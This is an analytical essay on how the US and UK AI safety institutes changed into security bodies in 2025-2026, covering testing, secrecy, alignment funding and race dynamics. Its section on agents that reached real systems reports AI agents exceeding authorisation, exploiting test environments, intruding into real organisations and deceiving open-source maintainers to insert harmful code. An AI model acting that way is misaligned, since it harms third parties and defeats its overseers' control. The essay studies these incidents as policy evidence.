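CAISI's later assessments put more weight on the gap between American and Chinese AI. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American models. It saw the release as a sign of growing depth in the Chinese industry. In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

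That last number is less exact than it sounds. CAISI combined scores from a set of benchmarks and compared each country's best publicly released models over time, and a different set of benchmarks could give a different gap. The comparison also leaves out stronger systems that American laboratories have not released publicly, and counting those would make the lead longer.

In August 2026 Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told Lutnick that China might be only three to six months behind. He wrote after the release of a stronger Chinese model, so both estimates could have been right when they were made. Even so, officials could cite whichever one supported their case for or against looser chip exports.

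CAISI must also secure American dominance of standards, so sceptics could more easily dismiss its tests of Chinese models if nobody else had tested them. The British institute has tested the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own cyber tasks, and in July 2026 the two institutes together tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their paper, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only cyber attacks. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by the 27th, so the testers had little time.

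The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models managed a full exploit, meaning they got their own code to run on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 managed none. This result is good news for an official who thinks of AI as a race.

But the testers also found that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone told it to and gave it access to the network. Its safeguards, in a passage Khanna quotes, "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". A small hospital with old software is not protected by the fact that an American model is better at hacking. A government can measure the gap between models to learn who is ahead, but to know how much harm to expect, it also has to measure what the weaker model can already do to a badly defended target.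 The Kimi K3 assessment includes both measurements. A report that gave only the gap in months would leave out the potential harm, which is what concerned governments at Bletchley.

### Forty evaluations that hardly anyone has seen

The best evidence that CAISI's testing has grown is NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test their models before and after release. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued but were renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

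Two details in the release suggest that the tests had not become a formality. Developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the underlying model could do if someone stole it or found a way round its refusals. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where staff can use knowledge of real weapons that they could never put into a public benchmark. British officials gave the same reason in 2023 for having the state do some of the testing.

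Experts from across the government may join the evaluations, and they comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce. When the American institute founded the taskforce in November 2024, its partners came from four departments besides Commerce. By May 2026, according to NIST, participants came from more than ten agencies. One department can contain several agencies, so the two counts are not quite comparable, but the group had clearly grown.

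CAISI has better access to models than the institute had when Biden's officials left. NIST gives the figure of 40 tests as a total "to date" and does not divide it by year, company or subject. Some of the tests may therefore date from before the renaming, and it is unclear how many were about biology or hacking.

Transformer reports that later the same month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the three new agreements.

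### Directors, money and influence

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and forced him out after four days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that he was asked to resign. According to the Post, this was because the White House had realised he used to work at Anthropic. That is believable, since the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk the month before, but it rests on press reports and the administration has not confirmed it.

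Chris Fall took over about a week later. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He resigned in July. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI as the administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese companies accused of training their models on the outputs of American ones. CAISI would be an obvious source of evidence on such accusations.

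Control has since moved towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a 12 October report that three senior officials would answer to Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center, and a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

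Critics told the news agency that political staff might soften findings to please the industry, while others expected the center to gain standing, and perhaps money, from being near the president. Both predictions are reasonable, since being near the president makes the center's findings more likely to be read and also easier to block.

CAISI could use the money. Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer counts $15 million for this year and puts the British budget at almost six times that. The extra $5 million is this year's share of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, on top of the $10 million from Congress. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. CAISI's core budget is the same $10 million that Araujo and colleagues recorded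 in 2024, although it now has more agreements, more companies and an extra mission to watch China. A House bill would raise the core budget to $20 million.

The staff seem to have changed less than their directors. Transformer describes the technical talent at CAISI as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety. Transformer's two sources said that testing and research had continued as they had under Biden.

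Even good testing is hard to count as oversight if it doesn't affect decisions. In June 2026, when the administration restricted foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable, CAISI appears to have tested the system only days before it went offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities, but according to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations had little influence on it.

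### What the institutes stopped publishing

The most important American change came in June 2026. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cites several people familiar with the matter who said the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The news came eight days after Trump's order on AI innovation and security, which assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to build classified cyber benchmarks.

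Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in a letter that his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Without disputing the order or the NSA's expertise, he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's papers on DeepSeek's security flaws had let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. This is a good argument for openness on dominance grounds, because a secret report on the weaknesses of Chinese models is of little use if the government wants the world to choose American ones.

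The Kimi K3 assessment appeared three weeks later, so the halt had at least one exception. The instruction may have covered only American models, or the British partner's involvement may explain the exception. By November, though, the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research. Staff continued to write guidance, including the October practices on incidents, so the halt applied to test results.

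The gap in the American record now includes Chinese propaganda and censorship, on which the AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to publish "as appropriate". Khanna complained in August that, according to press reports, the latest evaluations no longer gave results on that subject. The Kimi K3 paper, a preliminary study of cyber attacks, is weak evidence for his complaint on its own. If the reports are right, CAISI has stopped publishing on ideological slant, the one form of bias left on its list after it lost the work on discrimination and synthetic content.

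A paper that explained exactly how a model broke into a power company would help attackers, and a company might refuse to share an unreleased model if rivals could read about it. These are decent reasons to leave out details or delay a report, but not to withhold the main finding. The British institute, for example, publishes conclusions about dangerous cyber abilities together with advice on defence. The Associated Press notes that American car regulators crash vehicles into walls and share the data with the public.

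Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group in New York, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The British case suggests that secrecy is the larger part of the problem, because the UK institute kept publishing after the government put "security" in its name.

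### Continuity or narrowing?

One reading is that the work continued and only the labels changed. The British institute's record supports this well. It dropped bias as a subject, added crime, kept most of its other subjects and got better at testing. CAISI's record supports it in part, since the technical staff stayed and the tests for weapons and cyber attacks continued with more companies taking part. Supporters of this reading can also point out that the American institute's work was already narrower than critics remember. Rob Reich had described its tests as narrowly focused on national security while it still had "safety" in its name.

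The other reading is that both institutes increasingly measure what security agencies want measured. In the US, more agencies take part in the tests, the agreements allow for classified work, White House officials now supervise staff, and much of the published output has been about a rival. The evidence for Britain is weaker because it mostly concerns staff, such as a director from GCHQ, rather than what the institute tests.

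Little more than the name changed at the British institute, but the American institute's work changed more substantially. The largest change was in who sees its results. In 2024 it told the public what it had found in an American model. It now reports such findings to the government, where even the people making the decision sometimes seem not to listen. Outsiders cannot establish from what CAISI has released whether the subjects of its tests also narrowed.

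A list of the 40 evaluations, with the subject and date of each, would do much to settle whether the work changed. If tests of how agents behave and whether safeguards hold make up about the same share after June 2025 as before, the work continued. If they dwindle while cyber tests multiply, the critics are right. Comparing the original and renegotiated agreements would show whether the companies or the Commerce Department had ruled out any subject or any publication. Records of staff time would also help, because an institute can keep a subject on its list while nobody works on it. Such records matter for the British institute too, since Kyle said in Munich that some results would go only to allies, so its publications may not show all its work.

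The instruction of June 2026 would be the most revealing document. A worry about helping hackers would not explain why it stopped results on propaganda, and a wish to spare American companies embarrassment would not explain why it stopped reports on Chinese models.

None of this is likely to become public soon. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the government's voluntary testing framework. It reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office then declined to produce the key documents.

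## Does the security emphasis cover loss of human control?

Any national security agency would check whether models could help with weapons or cyber attacks, so attention to loss of control is a better measure of how much of the earlier safety concern survived. Security officials are used to asking who the attacker is, what they want and how to stop them. When an AI system acts outside human direction, there may be no attacker, and the system may belong to a domestic company that meant no harm.

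According to The Indian Express' *After incidents involving AI agents*, cyber security until recently meant defending computers against people, who might use AI as a tool. Many of a defender's methods depend on the attacker being a person. A government can threaten a foreign spy service with retaliation and a fraudster with prison, and it can try to keep a dangerous model away from both, but none of these methods works on the model itself.

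Loss of control resembles one familiar security problem, in which an employee with legitimate access turns against the employer. Banks guard against this by requiring two people to approve a large transfer, however honest they seem. Officials who see an AI system as a possibly disloyal employee can take similar precautions without first deciding whether it has motives.

### Kyle's letter of 24 February 2025

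Peter Kyle's letter to Chi Onwurah is good early evidence that British ministers meant "security" to include loss of control. In its last paragraph, Kyle wrote that the institute should think about tomorrow's security risks as well as today's. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he warned that without people directing AI systems, risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that the country must not ignore them.

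Here Kyle counted anything that could badly damage the economy or critical infrastructure as a security matter, whether or not anybody intended the damage. Ten days earlier, in the UK government's press release, he had used a narrower definition, promising protection from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions", which can only mean people. In Munich the same day, he said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", but he gave this only one sentence among his examples of weapons, hacking and fraud.

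Kyle's letter also committed him to less on loss of human control than on other subjects. He had "instructed" the institute to test models from anywhere and "launched" a team to study crime, but he only warned about risks from the models themselves.

### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under their oversight. In the UK government's press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". Kyle called alignment central to the institute's work of "safeguarding our national security". The release also described distrust as one of the largest barriers to adopting AI, so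 the fund served Kyle's economic argument too.

The fund began with more than £15 million. It offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, and venture capital for start-ups. Its backers included Canada's AI Safety Institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and two British public research funders. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety group Redwood Research.

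The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asked applicants to work on either preventing AI systems from endangering "our collective security" even if they try to, or building systems that do not try. A security engineer would recognise the first problem, because it is much like guarding against a disloyal employee. The second has no obvious equivalent in security work, since security staff are not expected to change attackers' intentions.

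More than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries, and 60 projects won funding, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute picked out three to show the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
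- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including the effects of letting a system remember or forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could help developers predict what kind of model they will get.

None of these projects depends on there being an adversary, and all of them would have suited a body with "safety" in its name. They are strong evidence that British research policy still covered loss of control after the name change.

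The fund's size and permanence are less impressive. New partners, including Microsoft and the Australian government's AI institute, raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of it, so companies whose systems are the problem are helping to pay for the search for a solution. That seems fair, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. The AI Security Institute had said that applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026, but by August it was telling applicants in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

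The October 2026 Budget gave the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury said the money was for testing AI systems, research and technical standards, and did not set aside a share for alignment. The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Treasury described the dangers as cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats", and the last phrase most naturally refers to threats from people using AI.

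### American research on control

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding in the AI Action Plan a week before the British fund opened. The American proposal has produced much less that is publicly visible, since the Wilson Center's audit described no DARPA programme of the kind the plan proposed.

At the exchange rate Transformer used, the British fund is worth about $36 million, more than three times CAISI's core annual budget. It covers several years of research and includes private money, but CAISI still could not run a fund of that size from its own budget.

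The voluntary practices that American agencies issued in October 2026 cover how a company should respond when an AI agent undermines its operators' controls. Research into why agents do this is separate work, and the case for an American fund to support it grew stronger in the summer of 2026.

### Agents that reached real systems

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that agents in a test of their cyber abilities had exploited weaknesses in the test environment and taken answers from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had got into real organisations' systems, The Indian Express reported. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations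 of unauthorised activity by its agents, and Meta and Google had each disclosed one escape from a test.

The British institute had an incident of its own. Between 25 and 28 July, while it was testing seven models on cyber security tasks, some agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
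|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived the volunteers who ran it. One of them rejected the code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

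Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about a fifth of its runs, but that rate can't be applied elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. Scientific American also reported that the agents did not break out of the institute's secure environment. Investigators could not tell when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

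These caveats weaken the case that the model was hostile, which nobody at the institute claimed. They do not fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. No one had told the agent to deceive anybody, and the institute said it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

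### Hacking, negligence or loss of control?

The same event can be a cyber attack, a failure by the people who ran the test, and a loss of control, and each description suggests a different response. An attack is a reason for organisations to strengthen their defences, carelessness is a reason for a government to punish or correct the company, and loss of control is a reason to do more research on the model or not release it.

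Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, used the language of crime when it told Reuters that it was aware of "hacking incidents affecting the sector", according to ITPro's *Reports*. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* also describes crimes in its headline, but "unprompted" suggests that no person ordered them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about loss of control, called the earlier American incidents cybercrimes too, according to The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?*. He said a human would face severe punishment for them, but he also saw them as evidence of something worse than crime.

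Anthropic attributed its own cases to misconfigured test environments. Bernard Montel, of the security company Tenable, told TechRadar that calling agents "rogue" was "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". He has a point, since an agent's tendencies don't excuse people who fail to contain it. But containment matters only because of those tendencies, and a better-configured test would have hidden the behaviour of Mythos 5 without changing it.

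The institute declared a security incident and is studying what happened "from both a cybersecurity and an AI alignment perspective". It said it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It concluded more generally that capable agents can cause harm when they exceed their authority, even if nobody is misusing them. Its advice to other organisations, however, was about ordinary cyber hygiene.

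The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used all three descriptions. In August he told The Indian Express that the models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions they had not been asked to take", which is close to a definition of loss of control. In a speech on 12 October he called on developers to build machines that "leave us human beings in charge", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. He then treated the Australian case as a warning that Britain's cyber defences would fail. He also told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not control, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026).

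The plainest official statement about loss of control came from Andy Burnham, prime minister since July. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The emphasis had changed markedly since January, when a minister argued in a House of Lords debate that Britain's resilience depended on being competitive in AI (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

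Burnham was relying on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They thought it possible, though highly uncertain, that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to oversee them. They found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Critics had thought the AI Security Institute no longer had a place for this kind of warning.

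### Why security agencies might cope

Kyle's supporters can fairly cite these events. The institute's security team found the July incident when it noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and ended it as it would have ended an intrusion. Containing an agent and expelling a hacker require many of the same skills. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and the institute are now working out how to respond to incidents involving agents, including how to help the people affected.

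People who work on security have also taken up the problem without treating it only as crime. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the conduct "genie behavior", presumably because a genie grants a wish in ways the wisher never wanted. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank that also works on nuclear command systems, has an initiative on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, the institute's head of AI security research, asks where routine AI development ends and such self-improvement begins.

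Security agencies may have an advantage in the most difficult research. Seth and Sankarapu, who doubt that tests of behaviour can rule out hidden aims, describe experiments in which simple statistical probes of a model's internal signals caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They warn that such methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the limits of behavioural tests on their own. The experiments also required access to the model's inner workings, which companies guard closely because a thief could copy the model. A government laboratory that already protects state secrets could more credibly promise to keep those workings secure than a university could.

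### What an alarm for hackers would miss

The opposing argument is that officials noticed the incidents of 2026 because they looked like hacking. Agents entered or tried to enter other people's computers, and left traces that security staff know how to find. An agent that harmed its own operator's work without touching anyone else's network might go undetected.

The institute's directors described something like this to Burnham. According to a summary in the Russian edition of the magazine Inc., each OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Nobody can check that much work in a day, so companies will have to let other AI systems do some of the checking, and mistakes those systems miss could affect the next model. The directors acknowledged that much of their evidence came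 from the companies' own estimates and that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress. But if they are right, people could gradually lose control of AI even at a company that has had no security breach.

Most of Burnham's domestic measures were cyber defences, which would not solve the problem of losing control of AI. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens rules for essential services and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. He also ordered a review of departments' defences after an attack on the welfare ministry that he said AI tools had enabled. To control AI itself, he proposed an international agreement, voluntary cooperation from companies, and standards that the institute would draft. An official could reasonably conclude from these measures that stopping hackers is urgent and loss of control can wait for international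 talks.

Treating models as national security assets can also keep them from the people who study loss of control. Politico, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. Narayan said in October that Britain had retained access to the most powerful models before release. For a while, though, the institute could not test Mythos 5.1, the successor to a model it had caught deceiving people, because no organisation outside the United States had it.

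So far Britain has done better at studying loss of control than at building a response to it. Its security bodies can handle AI systems that behave like intruders, and its security institute also funds research into the causes of loss of control through the Alignment Project. But they have not shown that officials would act on evidence that an AI system was deceptive if no attack had occurred.

### The definition of an incident

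The procedures that the cyber security centre and the institute are writing will be an early test of whether security policy covers loss of control. It does if they apply to an agent that deceives its own developers or disables their monitoring, even before it has harmed anyone else. If an "incident" requires unauthorised access to somebody's computer, such an agent would not count, and the critics are right. The American practices of October already use a definition that covers such an agent, but they are voluntary.

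Whether the security emphasis covers loss of control would be clearer from a government's decision about a particular model than from a definition. For example, testers might find that an unreleased model hides what it is doing from its overseers but is no better at hacking or biology than models already on sale. If a minister publicly asked the company to hold the model back solely because of that concealment, the minister would be treating loss of control as a security risk in its own right. If the minister only told the company that its customers should install their updates, Kyle's warning about "the models themselves" would have changed very little.

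## Does racing for dominance make catastrophe less likely?

During 2026, many of the people who build AI models came to see the race for dominance as a large part of the danger. But an official committed to American dominance would object to holding back a model that deceives its overseers, because a foreign rival could build and release a similar one anyway. On this view, the safest response to dangerous AI is for the United States to build it first.

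### The argument for being first

In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force on AI. "The risk of not being first is high", Clayton told the Wall Street Journal (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). He argued that coming second would add to the dangers, particularly those from adversaries, and that coming first would help the government deal with them. In September Trump had said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). Anthropic, which disagrees with Trump about a good deal, had also argued in May that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules and norms.

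The argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build far more powerful AI whether or not the United States does.
2. Whoever builds it first will set the terms for everyone else.
3. America's rivals would be less careful with it, or would put it to worse uses.
4. So the United States reduces the danger by getting there as fast as it can.

The claim that the first builder sets the terms is weaker than it sounds. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in one model turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes Anthropic for assuming that new abilities will spread almost immediately. If they spread slowly, a lead of several months may decide little. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh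 everything else. Clayton's argument depends on AI being powerful enough to settle the contest and still obeying the winner.

The claim about rivals combines two concerns, that they are careless and that they have bad intentions. An authoritarian government with a decisive lead could do great harm even if its systems worked perfectly, and this is the strongest reason for wanting America ahead. The evidence on carelessness is mixed. China's Kimi K3 had weak safeguards against cyber misuse, but the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 were running on American models.

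Even granting all of this, speed lowers the total risk only if it doesn't make American AI much more dangerous, and the margin may be small. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if America gets there first and 20% if China does, and that America has a 70% chance of being first. The overall risk is 13%. If racing raises America's chance of being first to 90%, the risk falls to 11%. But if haste also raises the danger of American AI from 10% to 13%, the overall risk is nearly 14%, higher than without racing. China might hurry too, which would raise the risk further. Clayton did not estimate how much danger haste adds, and without that estimate his conclusion does not follow.

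He gives a partial answer in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, where he recalls that America promoted aviation and aviation safety at the same time and says it will do the same with AI. The history is less encouraging than he suggests. In 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed promoting air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's mission because critics thought it conflicted with safety.

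### A model of the race

The opposing argument is that competition makes everyone less careful. A developer that fears losing skips a test or shortens a review, its rivals do the same to keep up, and all end up taking risks that none would have chosen alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the American laboratories this way in July. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone stopped.

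*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

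In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range over which capabilities vary represents how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. When the range is wide, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

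In a simple model of a race, two teams have capabilities that vary between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Their enmity is 1, meaning that losing is worth nothing to them. A team's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. If both teams have the same safety level and one lowers its own by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. It gains one point times its safety level from the extra wins, but loses half a point because the half of races it would have won anyway are now riskier. A team therefore benefits from lowering safety as long as its level is above 50%. Both teams stop there, and the winner has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken full precautions.

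The formulas in the paper show how this result changes when capabilities still vary between 0 and 1:

| Teams | Enmity | What each team knows about capabilities | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Nothing | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | Nothing | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% |

More competitors and more hostility both increase the danger, and so, to the researchers' surprise, does more information about the teams' capabilities. With full information, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival takes only a fifth of the full precautions, because taking more would make it worthwhile for the rival to gamble on overtaking it. A leader that is a full point ahead can take full precautions.

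This formula supports part of the case for dominance, since a longer lead makes the leader safer. It also means that halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead. But the teams in the model cannot choose to become more capable, so the model shows that having a lead is useful, not whether a country should take risks to gain one.

### Do the assumptions fit America and China?

The most important mismatch between the model and reality is who the competitors are. In the model, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the second-place team, and the second-place developer is usually another American company. In November Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even if China were ten years behind, OpenAI and Anthropic would still fear losing to each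 other. The enmity between them ought to be lower than between two hostile states, though a company that expects the winner to take most of an enormous market may behave as if it were high. Unlike the teams in the model, they share a government that could require both to take the same precautions.

Enmity matters most in the rivalry between the two countries, and the administration's language raises it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an enmity close to 1 when he said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in the New Indian Express, makes a similar point using a newer model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In that model, the harm from losing control can exceed the value of winning. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints, until the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more.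 A chip shortage does not increase that fear. If the model is right, persuading Beijing that the danger is real may do more for American safety than another export control.

Two other assumptions make the original model too gloomy. Armstrong and his colleagues assume that every precaution slows a developer down, but carelessness also causes delays. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. Parrack also estimates that America has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If computing power decides who wins, the range of capabilities is wide, and neither side gains much by skimping on safety.

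The assumption that the race has one finish line is harder to judge. Companies release new models every few months, so a team that loses one round can win the next. But if AI starts to build its own successors, a small lead could grow quickly, and the race would resemble the one in the model.

### How far behind is China?

The research group Epoch estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind the American frontier on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The article adds two months to that because American companies often hold back their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. In November Amodei said the lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. These estimates, like those from CAISI and Khanna earlier in the year, measure different things, so they don't establish whether the gap grew or shrank.

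The reason for the gap between American and Chinese AI matters more to the racing argument than its exact size. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The actual lead was about six and a half months shorter, and the institute attributed the difference to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, because they can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later and copy methods that Americans have already proved.

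The premise that others will build powerful AI anyway is true, but how soon they do so depends partly on America. A follower advances faster when the leader gives it more to copy. The article concludes that if American companies waited longer to release new models, their true lead would probably hold and might even widen. Limiting the computing power they use would shrink that lead but probably not eliminate it.

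The estimate of six and a half months rests on thin evidence, including experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, and other estimates are similar but vary considerably. Parrack also considers how slowing down could go wrong: China might pool its computing power in one project while American companies stay divided, or the export controls might fail. Both analyses therefore depend on keeping chips from China, but the administration had been willing to sell it some.

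### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people eventually signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried about intense competition while AI was speeding up AI research.

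The blogger Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later, without asking for an immediate slowdown. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan are uncertain how soon AI will automate its own development, and recommend preparations that would do little harm if fears about this prove exaggerated.

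Amodei (2026) went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he thought a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democracies, then attempting global coordination. He did not want to halt development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he held that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake America and its allies, so he also wanted tighter limits on chips and better protection against model theft.

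Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, but by his own account America's lead over China is rarely more than a year. If China kept going at its present speed, a delay that long would use up the lead. His plan works only if China also agrees to slow down, or if Chinese companies depend on American progress as much as ChinaTalk believes.

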